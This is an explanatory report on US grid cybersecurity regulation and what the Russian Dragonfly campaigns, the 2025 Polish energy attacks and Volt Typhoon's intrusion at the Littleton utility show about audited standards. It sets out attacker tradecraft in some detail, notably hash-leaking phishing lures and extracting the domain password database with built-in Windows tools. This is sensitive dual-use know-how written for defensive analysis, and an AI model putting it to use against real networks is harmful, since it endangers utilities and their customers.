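# What Russian and Chinese intrusions into US utilities show about audited security standards

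## How US utilities are regulated and audited for cybersecurity

Companies that run the US high-voltage electricity grid must follow mandatory cybersecurity standards. Auditors check whether they comply, and regulators can fine those that do not. Russian state hackers still broke into US energy firms in campaigns that became public in 2017 and 2018, and the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon was later found to have covert access to US infrastructure, in one documented case at a small Massachusetts utility. The lessons of these intrusions for audited standards depend on which computers the standards cover and what auditors examine. Those lessons also matter outside the electricity industry because audits are the planned check on AI developers' security.

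### Who writes, approves and enforces the rules

The present system grew out of two blackouts. After the first, which hit Ontario and the northeastern United States in November 1965, the power industry set up a coordinating body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). For decades NERC's reliability standards were voluntary. The second blackout came on 14 August 2003. Folkerth's *CIP low impact from the ground up*, a guide for companies new to the rules, lists failure to follow the voluntary standards among the blackout's major causes. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of grid reliability. The act also let FERC certify an organisation to develop binding standards, and FERC chose NERC.

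FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) sets out who writes, reviews and enforces the standards. NERC develops each standard and files it with FERC for review. FERC can order NERC to address a particular problem, but it does not write the standard itself. NERC delegates most monitoring and enforcement to regional entities, including ReliabilityFirst, where Folkerth works. FERC can also enforce a standard on its own. According to a FERC letter order (2026), about 1,673 US entities had to comply with NERC's reliability standards in June 2025.

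Changes to the standards take years. NERC asked FERC in July 2024 to approve a revised set of security standards, and FERC did so in March 2026. The revised standards take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), so companies must still follow the older versions.

The security rules within NERC's standards are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. FERC approved the first eight on 18 January 2008, and Binder (2008), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP)*, a FERC presentation from that April, counted 160 requirements in them. They became mandatory and enforceable on 1 July 2008, which, as Folkerth explains, means that registered companies must follow them and face audits and possible fines. The requirements were phased in from that date. FERC's *Order on Compliance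 Filing* (2009) describes only "certain" requirements as enforceable from that day, and NERC's plan gave companies three years to reach full compliance. Audits began in 2009, according to Sopata, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up*, the slides of a ReliabilityFirst workshop.

FERC approved the first version of the standards in 2008 but ordered NERC to change it. That version let a company apply the standards according to its "reasonable business judgment" and, in places, accept a risk instead of dealing with it. FERC told NERC to remove both exceptions. It kept a third, for measures that are not technically feasible on a given piece of equipment, but told NERC to write specific conditions for its use. The second version, in 2010, made the simpler of these changes.

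### Business networks and control networks

A utility's business network consists of office computers, email and file servers. Its control network, also called operational technology (OT) or industrial control systems (ICS), monitors and operates physical equipment.

Sopata and colleagues explain the difference with the Purdue model, a common scheme that sorts a company's computers into numbered levels. Levels 5 and 4 are the business side. Level 5 holds the email and web servers that face the internet, and Level 4 holds ordinary desktop computers used for browsing and spreadsheets. Level 3 is for operations, and a typical machine there is the historian, a database of readings from the equipment. Level 2 has the supervisory systems, chiefly SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software control-room operators use to monitor distant substations and send them commands. Level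 1 consists of relays and small controllers that act within milliseconds. Level 0 consists of the physical parts, such as circuit breakers, valve actuators and temperature sensors.

An intruder who reads a manager's email at Level 4 must still find a connection down to Level 2 or Level 1 before he can open a circuit breaker. Such connections usually exist, because engineers want plant readings on their office computers and equipment vendors want to service their products remotely. Much of a utility's security work is keeping these connections few and controlled.

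Control equipment also stays in service longer than business equipment and changes less often, and its owners can tolerate very little downtime. Software errors, which are routine in business systems, can kill people when they occur in control systems, according to the slides.

### Which systems the standards cover

The CIP standards cover only some of utilities' control systems. They apply to the Bulk Electric System, which consists of large generators and high-voltage lines, generally those of 100 kV and above. They don't cover most local distribution, which carries power through a town to its houses at lower voltages.

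Within the Bulk Electric System, the rules for a computer system depend on its impact rating, which reflects how much its loss or misuse would harm the grid. Under the first version of the standards, each company identified its own critical assets using its own risk assessment method. Version 5, which FERC approved in 2013 and which became enforceable in 2016, introduced high, medium and low ratings with set criteria. *NERC CIP Standards* (Niedermaier, 2026), a teaching document made with AI assistance, gives simplified thresholds of 3,000 MW for high-impact control centres and 1,500 MW for medium-impact generation. Further criteria apply, including some for substations. Low impact covers everything else in the Bulk Electric System, so its lower threshold is in effect the 100 kV boundary. Most covered systems are low impact and face fewer requirements, according to FERC's *Order No. 918;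 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026).

An invented utility of some size makes the pattern easier to see.

| Part of the utility | Network | Standing under the CIP standards |
|---|---|---|
| Email, payroll and file servers at head office | Business | Outside |
| SCADA in a control centre that balances 3,500 MW of generation | Control | High impact |
| Control system shared by all units of an 1,800 MW gas plant | Control | Medium impact |
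| Relays in a 138 kV substation | Control | Low impact |
| Remote-controlled switches on 12 kV lines in town | Control | Outside, as local distribution |

The utility must draw an electronic security perimeter around the networked systems in the second and third rows. This is a logical border that outside traffic may cross only at access points the utility has identified and controls, usually firewalls. An office server can come under some of the rules if it supports the protected systems, for instance by checking the logins of people connecting from outside the perimeter. Otherwise the rules don't cover the head office, even if it shares a building with a strictly regulated control centre.

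The 138 kV substation does not need such a perimeter. For its low-impact sites, the utility writes a security plan covering six subjects: staff awareness, physical security, electronic access, incident response, portable devices and media, and remote access by vendors. According to Sopata and colleagues, the utility must list the substation but need not list the devices inside it. They advise listing the devices anyway, because a company should know what it is protecting. They also warn that attackers can use a low-impact system to reach a more important one, and that many small systems together can pose a significant threat.

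Nuclear plants have their own mandatory cybersecurity rule, although the same slides call the CIP standards the only mandatory and enforceable ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the main regulator of nuclear plants, issued the rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in 2009. It requires a plant's operator to provide high assurance that the digital systems behind safety, security and emergency response are adequately protected against cyber attacks up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's official description of the adversary a plant must be ready for. The CIP standards set out measures and objectives but don't define an attacker that the utility must withstand.

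A small municipal or cooperative utility that buys its power and delivers it over low-voltage lines has no reactor, so the NRC's rule does not apply to it. If it also owns no part of the Bulk Electric System, the CIP standards do not apply either, and its cybersecurity depends on its board, any state requirements and the advice it chooses to take. Some distribution companies are subject to the CIP standards because they own equipment that the bulk grid relies on, such as large automatic schemes that cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse.

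### One rule, from its text to the fine

Remote access shows how a requirement works in practice. An engineer at the invented utility who wants to adjust the control centre's SCADA system from home needs what the CIP standards call Interactive Remote Access. Under CIP-005 (Requirement R2, Part 2.1), all such access must go through an Intermediate System, a separate machine between the outside user and the control system.

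*CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025), a presentation for companies that the Texas regional entity oversees, shows a remote user reaching SCADA through an Intermediate System and then a firewall. The user connects to the Intermediate System over an encrypted link that ends there, and proves their identity with more than one factor, such as a password and a code from a token. Only then can they open a second connection from the Intermediate System through the firewall to SCADA. The user's home laptop never connects directly to SCADA, which keeps an infection on the laptop one step away from it. The utility must also be able to see which vendор remote sessions are active and cut them off.

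The utility then has to prove that it complies. Each standard includes "measures", which are examples of acceptable proof, and for this rule they are documents such as network diagrams. Folkerth stresses that the measures are not themselves enforceable, and that a company showing compliance in another way has committed no violation. According to ReliabilityFirst's *Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019), which covers an earlier version of the same standard, the audit team will read the firewall's ruleset and look for any protocol capable of interactive access that the firewall lets in from somewhere other than an Intermediate System. A forgotten rule that admits remote-desktop traffic straight from the office network is an audit finding even if nobody has ever used that route.

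This test covers the routes a connection can take, and it is fairly hard to pass with paperwork alone. ReliabilityFirst explains that auditors go by the protocol because they cannot determine which software on the remote machine started a connection. Even a ruleset with no faults doesn't show whether an engineer's password was used by the engineer or by someone else.

If the utility violates a requirement, the regional entity assesses the violation and can propose a penalty, based partly on two ratings. The Violation Risk Factor (lower, medium or high) is based on how much danger a violation of that requirement creates for the grid, and the Violation Severity Level on how badly the utility missed the requirement. Risk factors are a matter of judgement, and regulators have disagreed about them. In 2008 NERC proposed a "lower" factor, which by definition marks a requirement as administrative,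 for the rule on protecting devices that control and monitor access to the electronic security perimeter. FERC made NERC raise it to medium, and did the same for the rule that passwords change at least once a year.

Niedermaier puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day and says one utility paid $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations. If these figures are right, the utility paid an average of about $79,000 per violation, or about 8% of the maximum for a single day. The figures may be unreliable, because the document also misdates FERC's first approval of the standards to 2006.

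### What an audit tests

The remote-access check is typical of an audit, which establishes whether the company had the required measures in place on the covered systems throughout the review period, and whether it can document this. Many requirements are easy to check this way because they include a date or deadline. A utility must name one senior manager as responsible for CIP compliance and record the date of the appointment. According to Niedermaier's summary, it must also evaluate security patches within 35 days, withdraw a departing employee's access within 24 hours and assess its vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. An auditor can compare the logs with these deadlines. Between on-site audits, which Niedermaier describes as multi-day reviews every three years, companies certify their own compliance annually, undergo spot checks and report any violations they find.

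Compliance audits include neither an attempted break-in by a skilled team nor a search of the network for intruders. The vulnerability assessment comes closest to a break-in test, but the utility arranges it, and auditors confirm only that it took place and that the utility followed up on the results. A utility with complete records could therefore pass while an intruder was in its network. Missing a deadline could cause a utility to fail even if nobody had ever attacked it.

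Passing an audit still has some value. To pass, the invented utility has to identify its important control systems, close the direct routes into them and require a second factor for remote logins, and some companies would probably do less of this if nobody checked. Sopata and colleagues at the regional entity describe the CIP standards as a minimum. Their chart places the low, medium and high requirements as successive baselines above unacceptable performance, with voluntary frameworks such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology reaching further towards great performance. FERC calls the standards "objective-based", meaning that each company may choose the approach to compliance that best suits its systems, so two utilities with quite different defences can both pass.

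## The Russian campaigns revealed in 2017 and 2018

Russian state hackers worked their way into energy companies from 2012 to 2017, when US utilities were already undergoing CIP audits. The most detailed public account is the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021). In August of that year, a federal grand jury in Kansas charged three officers of the FSB, a Russian intelligence and law enforcement agency, with hacking energy firms around the world. Prosecutors allege that the officers, Pavel Akulov, Mikhail Gavrilov and Marat Tyukov, worked in a unit of the FSB's Center 16 that security researchers call Dragonfly, Energetic Bear or Berserk Bear. The unit allegedly wanted lasting, hidden access to energy companies' computers so that Russia could disrupt them if it chose. Russia has denied targeting critical infrastructure.

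The campaign had two phases. In the first, which lasted until 2014, the attackers spread a malicious program called Havex, partly by hiding it in software updates. In the second, called Dragonfly 2.0, they mostly stole passwords and used them to log in.

### Havex, 2012 to 2014

Control engineers regularly download software from the makers of their equipment, and the attackers exploited this. Prosecutors allege that in August 2012 Tyukov and others broke into the website of a foreign maker of SCADA and automation products and obtained its administrator's password. In November they copied some of the company's drivers, the small programs that let a computer work with a particular device. During 2013 and 2014, customers who downloaded certain drivers from the company received Havex with them. Havex opened a back door for the attackers, and one of its components searched the customer's network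 for control devices.

The Justice Department counts more than 17,000 infected devices in the United States and elsewhere, including controllers at power companies. One infected update turned up on a SCADA device at a US power plant. Prosecutors don't name the plant or allege that the attackers operated its equipment.

In December 2012 the group attacked the website of a consultancy that serves US nuclear companies and stole the usernames and passwords of more than 10,000 users. Hundreds of these users worked at organisations the group later targeted, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Wolf Creek, a nuclear operator in Kansas. The group entered Wolf Creek's own network more than four years after the theft.

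Security researchers exposed the group in 2014, and it went quiet. *Dragonfly*, a September 2017 report by the security company Symantec, traced the group's return to December 2015, when energy firms received malicious emails disguised as invitations to a New Year's Eve party. Symantec connected the two phases through shared malware, including a back door that it had never seen any other group use. Symantec would not say who was behind the attacks. Some of the code contained Russian and some contained French, and the company suspected that one of the languages was a false clue.

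### From supplier to utility

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI described the route into utilities in *Russian Government Cyber Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2018), alert TA18-074A from US-CERT, the DHS team that issued such warnings. The attackers began with staging targets, often suppliers with weaker security, and used those firms' computers and email accounts to approach the intended victims. They appear to have picked their targets deliberately, and many of the suppliers already did business with those victims.

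Some of these footholds were years old. Prosecutors date the break-in at a Michigan construction company to early 2014. By October 2015 the attackers had created four administrator accounts there, with names resembling those of ordinary system processes. In early 2017 they used one of the accounts to set up mailboxes for fictitious employees.

*America's Electric Grid Has a Vulnerable Back Door* (Smith and Barry, 2019), a Wall Street Journal investigation, traces another chain of attacks using documents, computer records and interviews. It began at All-Ways Excavating, a 15-person construction company in Oregon that works with utilities. On 2 March 2017 the attackers used an employee's mailbox to send his customers a link to a supposed agreement. That day, computers at more than 300 internet addresses contacted the hijacked website behind the link. An employee of a small professional-services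 firm in Corvallis entered her username and password there, and by the end of the day the attackers were in her company's network. They created a hidden administrator account for themselves. In June they began using the firm's network to approach other companies, and within a month they had targeted at least six energy firms.

The attackers also replied to victims who wrote back. About two weeks after the first message, the office manager of another excavating company received a second one and answered that the account had probably been hacked. The attackers assured her that the message was genuine. She called the supposed sender and learned that it was fake.

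The attackers usually sent energy companies a job application, posing as a control engineer. Opening the attached résumé made the recipient's computer request a file from a server the attackers controlled. In making the request, the computer could send the username and a hash of the password without the user typing anything. A hash is a scrambled form of the password, from which an attacker can often recover the original by repeated guessing.

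According to the US Department of Justice, the attackers also planted code on at least six websites of interest to energy engineers between December 2016 and June 2017. Visiting one of these sites was enough to trigger the same leak of login details. One site belonged to a New York renewable energy company, where an employee had opened a false résumé on 29 May. About a week later, the attackers used that employee's login to add the code to the company's website.

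In July 2018 the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center (NCCIC), the DHS hub for cyber incidents, explained in public web briefings how the attackers used the passwords. According to the slides, *Russian Activity Against Critical Infrastructure* (2018), every victim had internet-facing systems with single-factor login, typically just a password. The attackers came in through virtual private networks, web-based email and remote desktop connections. NCCIC gave no figures for companies that had the same kind of login but weren't breached, so the finding can't show how much single-factor login added to the risk.

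Once inside a utility's business network, the attackers searched its file servers and copied information about its control systems, including the names of equipment vendors, reference documents, network designs and layout diagrams. Such files can sit on an ordinary office server. The attackers also copied saved settings for remote connections from a jump box, a machine that technicians use to pass from the business network to the control network. In the last step NCCIC described, they reached a human-machine interface (HMI), the screen from which an operator watches and controls equipment, and downloaded configuration data and screenshots.

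The attackers obtained some control-system information without breaking in. US-CERT found that they had downloaded a small photograph from a company's public human resources page. At full size, it showed the models and status of control equipment in the background.

Symantec found that the attackers mostly used widely available malware and standard administration programs. It found no use of zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to a program's maker. The attackers entered some suppliers through a flaw in a security product, but prosecutors think some of these victims had probably not installed available patches. After finishing with a machine, the attackers often deleted their tools, their screenshots and parts of its logs, which limits later attempts to reconstruct what they did.

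### Wolf Creek, May 2017

The US Department of Justice gives an almost day-by-day account of the intrusion at Wolf Creek Nuclear Operating Corporation, which runs a nuclear power plant near Burlington, Kansas.

On 5 May 2017, seven Wolf Creek employees received nearly identical emails within about five minutes from the false accounts at the Michigan construction company. In one, a "Kevin North" claimed more than ten years' experience with industrial control software and attached a résumé. Akulov had researched Wolf Creek beforehand, and the attackers chose people who were likely to have access to control systems or to data about those systems.

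On 11 May the attackers logged in as one of the seven, whom prosecutors call Employee 1. Within minutes they stored a back-door program among the employee's files. Later that day Gavrilov placed a doctored shortcut in the folders of several employees. When a user opened one of these folders, even without clicking the shortcut, the computer tried to fetch the shortcut's icon from the attackers' server and sent the user's login details in the process.

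The attackers used Employee 1's account dozens of times up to 17 May. On 15 May they added programs that collected usernames and password hashes from traffic inside the network. They also sent out more false applications that day, including one that Gavrilov had helped to write. That one went to Employee 1, whose account they had already controlled for four days.

From 18 May the attackers used the account of an employee who was not among the eight recipients that prosecutors list. They had evidently obtained this login from inside the network. They used it to download and store more malware until 29 May, 18 days after they first got in.

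All of this took place on Wolf Creek's business network, which, according to the indictment, had no direct connection to any control devices. In July 2017, BloombergNEF's *Russians Are Said to Be Suspects in Nuclear Site Hackings* reported a stronger claim from the company's spokeswoman, that the operational computers were completely separate from the corporate network. The indictment does not confirm complete separation, because two networks without a direct connection can still share a jump box or exchange files. It does support the conclusion that the attackers did not reach the plant's controls, since prosecutors had reason to describe the damage fully and allege no such access. Government officials also told Bloomberg that the controls had not been reached.

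According to the same Bloomberg report, one of the hackers' tools carried a senior engineer's stolen login and tried to connect to computers that outsiders could not reach. An unnamed security expert thought its purpose might have been to find the generating plant's systems. At a nuclear site, these systems are often more modern than the reactor controls, many of which are decades old and not digital.

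The intrusions became public within a month. On 27 June, *Nuclear breach opens new chapter in cyber struggle* (Sobczak and Behr, 2017), published by E&E News, reported that US authorities were investigating a breach at several nuclear sites under the code name "Nuclear 17". The next day DHS and the FBI sent utilities a confidential alert that mistakenly named Wolf Creek, and the name soon reached the press. *Russian Hackers Targeting U.S. Nuclear Plants*, a summary of the July coverage in the trade magazine POWER, reported that officials had told the Washington Post that the hackers had seen personnel files and business information and that there was no sign they could control power systems.

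Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS cybersecurity official, told Smith and Barry that intelligence officials had seen signs of the wider campaign in the summer of 2016. That December, five months before the emails to Wolf Creek, an FBI agent visited an Illinois publisher of engineering magazines to warn that attackers had planted a malicious file on one of its sites.

### How many companies the attackers breached

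Many employees at US organisations opened the phishing attachments, but prosecutors say that firewalls or the victims themselves stopped most of the malicious activity before the attackers could use the stolen logins. The theft depended on the victim's computer making a file-sharing connection to a server on the open internet, which an office rarely needs. A firewall that blocked such connections kept the password hash inside the company even after an employee had opened the file.

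Because a single working login could be enough to enter a company, the attackers could have breached a fair number of companies even if most of their attempts were blocked. The published counts are hard to compare because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3,300 email accounts at more than 500 organisations | Recipients of emails sent through the Michigan company, February to May 2017 | US Department of Justice |
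| More than 170 organisations | The US share of those 500 | US Department of Justice |
| "Hundreds of victims" | Organisations "targeted or affected", in energy and other sectors | NCCIC |
| At least a dozen | US power plants breached, according to current and former officials in July 2017 | BloombergNEF |
| At least 60 targeted, about two dozen breached | Utilities, some of those targeted being outside the United States, according to a Symantec director | Smith and Barry |

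The figure of "hundreds" caused the most confusion. NCCIC applied the word "victims" to organisations that the attackers had only targeted, so a company whose firewall blocked every attempt could count as a victim. Jonathan Homer, who led the DHS industrial control systems group, said at the first briefing that the attackers had compromised "quite a few" of the hundreds, but he gave no number (Sobczak and Behr, 2018, *Russian hacking attempts alarm election and energy watchers*).

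The two estimates of breaches don't conflict. One utility may own several plants, Symantec's figure may include foreign companies, and investigators had another year and a half to find victims before the later estimate. But nobody has published either list of victims. Smith and Barry found that the government was unsure how many utilities and suppliers the attackers had compromised.

The companies' own statements can't establish how many utilities were breached. PacifiCorp, a large western utility, told Smith and Barry that no attack campaign had compromised it. The head of information security at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs most of the Pacific Northwest's high-voltage lines, doubted that it had been breached but acknowledged that it was possible. Other companies learned of their breach only when federal investigators arrived, so a company could sincerely deny a breach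 and be wrong. The number of breached utilities was probably in the tens, well below the "hundreds" in the headlines.

### Whether they "could have thrown switches"

The government's account became more serious as it investigated. US-CERT published the first public alert, *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, in October 2017. It said the activity had begun by May 2017 but did not name Russia, and it described one case in which the attackers had reached business computers holding control-system data from generating facilities. The March 2018 alert attributed the activity to the Russian government, dated its start to March 2016 or earlier, and described "multiple" such cases. It also included a partly reconstructed picture of an operator's screen that the attackers had accessed.

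The strongest public claim came with the July 2018 briefings. Homer told the Wall Street Journal that the attackers "got to the point where they could have thrown switches". According to the Journal's report of 23 July, partly reproduced in a digest by SEJ (2018), a journalists' society, the attackers had entered supposedly isolated utility networks with relative ease.

DHS narrowed the claim the next day. Its spokesperson, Lesley Fulop, said that the attackers had targeted hundreds of companies, but that the control system they reached belonged to "a very small generation asset" whose shutdown would not have affected the larger grid (POWER, *DHS Warns that Russians Hacked Control Rooms*). Christopher Krebs, the DHS official in charge of infrastructure protection, later told a conference that the first briefing had lacked context and that the asset was a renewable one, E&E News reported.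 Tom Fanning, the head of the utility Southern Company, thought it was perhaps one or two wind turbines.

Robert Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, objected to talk of switches and blackouts. He told POWER that the intrusions were "incredibly concerning" but closer to reconnaissance than to an imminent blackout. Security Boulevard (2018) quoted him as saying that the attackers had been taking screenshots of operators' screens.

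These statements are compatible for that one small generator. Homer described what the attackers could do, since an operator's screen usually accepts commands as well as showing readings. Lee described what they did, and NCCIC's own slides support him because they record copied data and screenshots but no physical effects. Fulop described how little effect switching the generator off would have had. The first headlines were misleading because they linked control of one minor asset with the idea of blackouts across the country.

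Accounts differ on how many utilities' control systems the attackers reached. Fulop spoke of a single incident. But according to Smith and Barry, Homer said in briefings to utilities that summer that the attackers had entered the control-system areas of "utilities", in the plural, through poorly protected jump boxes, and had the same access as a technician. Vikram Thakur, the Symantec director who gave the estimate of two dozen breaches, put the number of utilities whose control systems were reached at eight or more.

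Tom Alrich, a consultant on the CIP standards, at first thought the briefings exaggerated, but these accounts changed his mind. When Homer repeated in August 2018 that the attackers had "had access to the button", Alrich (2018) pointed out that the Journal's article now described access to SCADA systems. Utilities keep those in control centres, so the statement did not fit the official story of a small generator. Alrich had also assumed that the Russians wanted to cause a cascading failure of the high-voltage grid, which would require access to its best-defended systems, until the Journal's reconstruction persuaded him otherwise. Two of the companies approached through the Corvallis firm had helped to build independent power supplies for Army bases, and an attacker can cut off a single base through a small plant or a local substation. Alrich (2019), in *The Russian attacks*, concluded that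 the attackers might have entered several utility control centres.

Thakur's point about motive is persuasive because it explains why a state would spend time on small companies. It is weaker evidence of what the attackers reached. He named no utilities, and some of his eight may be outside the United States. "Reaching" a control system could also mean anything from copying a screenshot to holding a working login. In its 2017 report, Symantec inferred possible access to operational systems partly from screenshot files with "cntrl" in their names. DHS, however, had a reason to play down the breach after its first briefing caused alarm. The public evidence firmly supports only one case, at a small US generator, but there may have been more.

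### The same unit in 2025 and 2026

Dragonfly returned to the news after attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025. *Energy Sector Incident Report*, by Poland's national cyber incident team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms and on a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that link each site to its distribution operator. The operators lost contact with the sites and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software stopped a program designed to destroy data.

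On the same day, attackers also reached physical equipment at a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. CERT Polska disclosed this attack only in August 2026. According to its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. They entered through a private mobile data network, where a configuration error let any connected device communicate with any other. The operators responded quickly, and customers did not lose their heating.

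Several of the methods resemble those of 2017. At the wind and solar farms and at the larger plant, the attackers logged in through remote-access accounts that had no second factor. Inside the larger plant, they moved through jump boxes, took screenshots and looked for machines with "scada" in their names. The first suspicious activity there was in March 2025, about nine months before the attempted destruction, but CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers carried out both.

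Investigators disagree about who was behind the attacks. CERT Polska (2026) found that the servers, routers and traffic patterns largely matched those of the group known as Dragonfly, Berserk Bear or Static Tundra. An FBI report from August 2025 had linked these names to Center 16, the FSB unit in the US indictment, according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. The security company ESET and Lee's company, Dragos, attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to Sandworm, another Russian state group, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

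The similar methods don't show which group was responsible, because many groups steal logins and take screenshots. Before these attacks, the group that copied operators' screens in the United States was publicly known only for gaining access and taking information. If CERT Polska is right, these are that group's first publicly described destructive attacks, but if ESET and Dragos are right, a different group carried them out.

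## Volt Typhoon and the Littleton utility

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government and several allies attribute to the Chinese state. Microsoft (2023) publicly named the group on 24 May 2023, after finding it in the networks of US infrastructure organisations, and reported that it had been active since mid-2021. Its victims included communications, utility, transportation and government organisations in Guam, a US territory in the western Pacific, and elsewhere in the United States. Also on 24 May, the cybersecurity authorities of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint advisory on the group's methods (Lostri, 2023).

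Each security company names hacking groups based on the evidence it has seen, so one group can have many names. Volt Typhoon is also called Vanguard Panda, Bronze Silhouette and Insidious Taurus. Dragos tracks an overlapping group that it calls VOLTZITE. China has denied involvement in the intrusions, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*.

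### Why US agencies expect disruption

Microsoft said Volt Typhoon typically spied and wanted to stay hidden for as long as possible. It had only moderate confidence that the group was also developing the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

The US government made a broader and firmer claim less than nine months later in advisory AA24-038A, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which NSA (2024) announced on 7 February. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners jointly produced the advisory. The three US agencies had high confidence that Volt Typhoon was prepositioning itself. They believed it was gaining access to business networks so that it could later move into control networks and disrupt them.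 They had confirmed intrusions mainly in the communications, energy, transportation and water sectors.

The agencies found signs that the group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years. Those break-ins must date from early 2019 or earlier, more than two years before the start date Microsoft gave.

The agencies based their judgement about Volt Typhoon's purpose on their work helping victims respond to intrusions. Spies usually keep taking documents, but Volt Typhoon mostly collected passwords, learned the network's layout and then did very little. It returned to the same organisations over several years to collect passwords again, which kept its access working after employees had changed theirs. At one victim it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. The documents it did take included diagrams of SCADA systems, relays and switchgear.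 It also tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment. At one victim it entered a control system and could have entered a second.

These observations show that the group was strongly interested in control systems, but its purpose is still an inference. Dragos had not seen it cause any disruption by early 2024, and a foreign intelligence service might want diagrams of the US grid only as intelligence. Espionage is a less convincing explanation for the smaller victims, some of which had little cybersecurity and served larger organisations or important locations. A small utility has few secrets worth years of effort, but a working login there would be useful in a conflict. The agencies' reading is therefore more likely than pure espionage, although the same access would serve both purposes.

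### Living off the land

Volt Typhoon rarely brings its own software into a network. It uses stolen accounts and the administration tools already on the victim's machines, a practice known as living off the land. CISA and its partners described a typical intrusion in enough detail to follow it step by step:

1. The attackers break into a device that faces the internet, such as a firewall, through a flaw in its software. They then obtain an administrator's login, which they sometimes find stored on the device itself.
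2. They connect through the victim's virtual private network (VPN) with that login, as an employee working from home would. From there they open a remote desktop session on the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for a Windows network.
3. Windows locks the password database while the server is running. To get around the lock, the attackers make a snapshot of the disk with vssadmin, a tool that comes with Windows. They copy the database out of the snapshot with ntdsutil, another Windows tool.
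4. They take the copy away and work out passwords from the hashes on their own computers, where the victim cannot see the guessing.
5. They sign in with whichever accounts they need and look for a way into the control systems.

A malware scanner looks for programs that match or resemble known malware, so it would find almost nothing in these steps. Both tools are part of Windows, and administrators have ordinary reasons to run them, such as using Ntdsutil to help set up a new domain controller. The attackers' sign-ins also look normal to the server because they use the right password.

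Microsoft recommended behavioural monitoring instead, which means looking for ordinary tools and accounts being used in unusual ways. Volt Typhoon makes this difficult too, by sending its connections through hacked routers in homes and small offices and deleting selected log entries. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours so it would not trigger an alert.

The method leaves traces. Windows can record a new copy of the password database in an application log, which tends to last longer than the security log. But somebody has to read the log and recognise the entry as abnormal, and CISA and its partners found that many organisations have no record of what normal activity on their network looks like.

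Evicting the attackers is also harder than deleting a malicious program. Patching the firewall does not shut out someone who already holds valid passwords. CISA tells victims to assume the attackers have the whole password database and to reset every account.

In some Volt Typhoon intrusions, responders have found Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, and remote-access programs named to look like ordinary software. A scanner is more likely to detect these, but the group did not need them in most cases.

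### The intrusion at Littleton

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supplies water to Littleton and electricity to Littleton and Boxborough, two towns about 30 miles northwest of Boston. It runs no power plants and is not part of the Bulk Electric System.

The main account of the intrusion is a 2025 case study by Dragos, which sells the monitoring product praised in the study. The utility's general manager, Nick Lawler, gave his account to the American Public Power Association, the trade body for community-owned utilities. The association isn't neutral either, since the utility got its Dragos sensors through the association's federally funded programme. Lawler is still the better source on the utility's weaknesses, because he admitted to several that reflect badly on it.

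One weakness was an unpatched firewall. Lawler told the association that a contractor responsible for the utility's security had not installed a patch. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, however, he said the firewall had a zero-day flaw. A summary by the research organisation MITRE of an article in the trade publication *Dark Reading* describes the flaw as a year old. Lawler may have meant that the flaw was originally a zero-day, one unknown to the firewall's maker. Such a flaw can still be exploited on unpatched firewalls after the maker learns of it. Even if the flaw was a year old only by the time the intrusion was discovered, it was already known when the attackers entered in February 2023. The missed patch is therefore the more convincing explanation.

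The utility learned of the intrusion from the FBI. On Friday 17 November 2023, Lawler took a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. The caller said that Volt Typhoon had hacked about 200 critical infrastructure organisations, including Littleton, and asked Lawler to click on a link sent to his personal email address. Lawler suspected a scam. He took down the agent's name and rang the local FBI office, but remained doubtful until federal agents arrived on Monday morning. The Record reports that the FBI called his deputy, David Ketchen, but gives the same days.

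Dragos does not mention the FBI in its case study, so a reader could easily conclude that its product discovered the intrusion. Lawler says the sensors had been on the utility's control equipment for a month or two before the FBI called, and he does not credit them with any warning. The utility had not finished setting up the system or the threat-hunting service that went with it. After the call, Dragos sped up the work, and the sensors helped establish when and where the attackers had moved. Dragos saw them move between machines through Windows file sharing and remote desktop connections. The Record reported that the utility contacted Dragos only after the discovery, but Lawler and Dragos both say the installation began earlier.

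Dragos told SecurityWeek (*China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*) that the attackers had collected data on the utility's control systems and were trying to take operating procedures and data on the physical layout of its grid. Such data would help an attacker decide where to strike. Investigators found that the compromised information included no sensitive customer data. Dragos has not published a list of the files, and it told The Record that continuing law enforcement operations limited what it could share.

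### How long the attackers stayed

Dragos also told SecurityWeek that the attackers had been in the network for "more than 300 days". The dates don't support this as a figure for dwell time, the time between entry and discovery. The attackers entered in February and the FBI called on 17 November, between 262 and 289 days later, or about eight and a half to nine and a half months.

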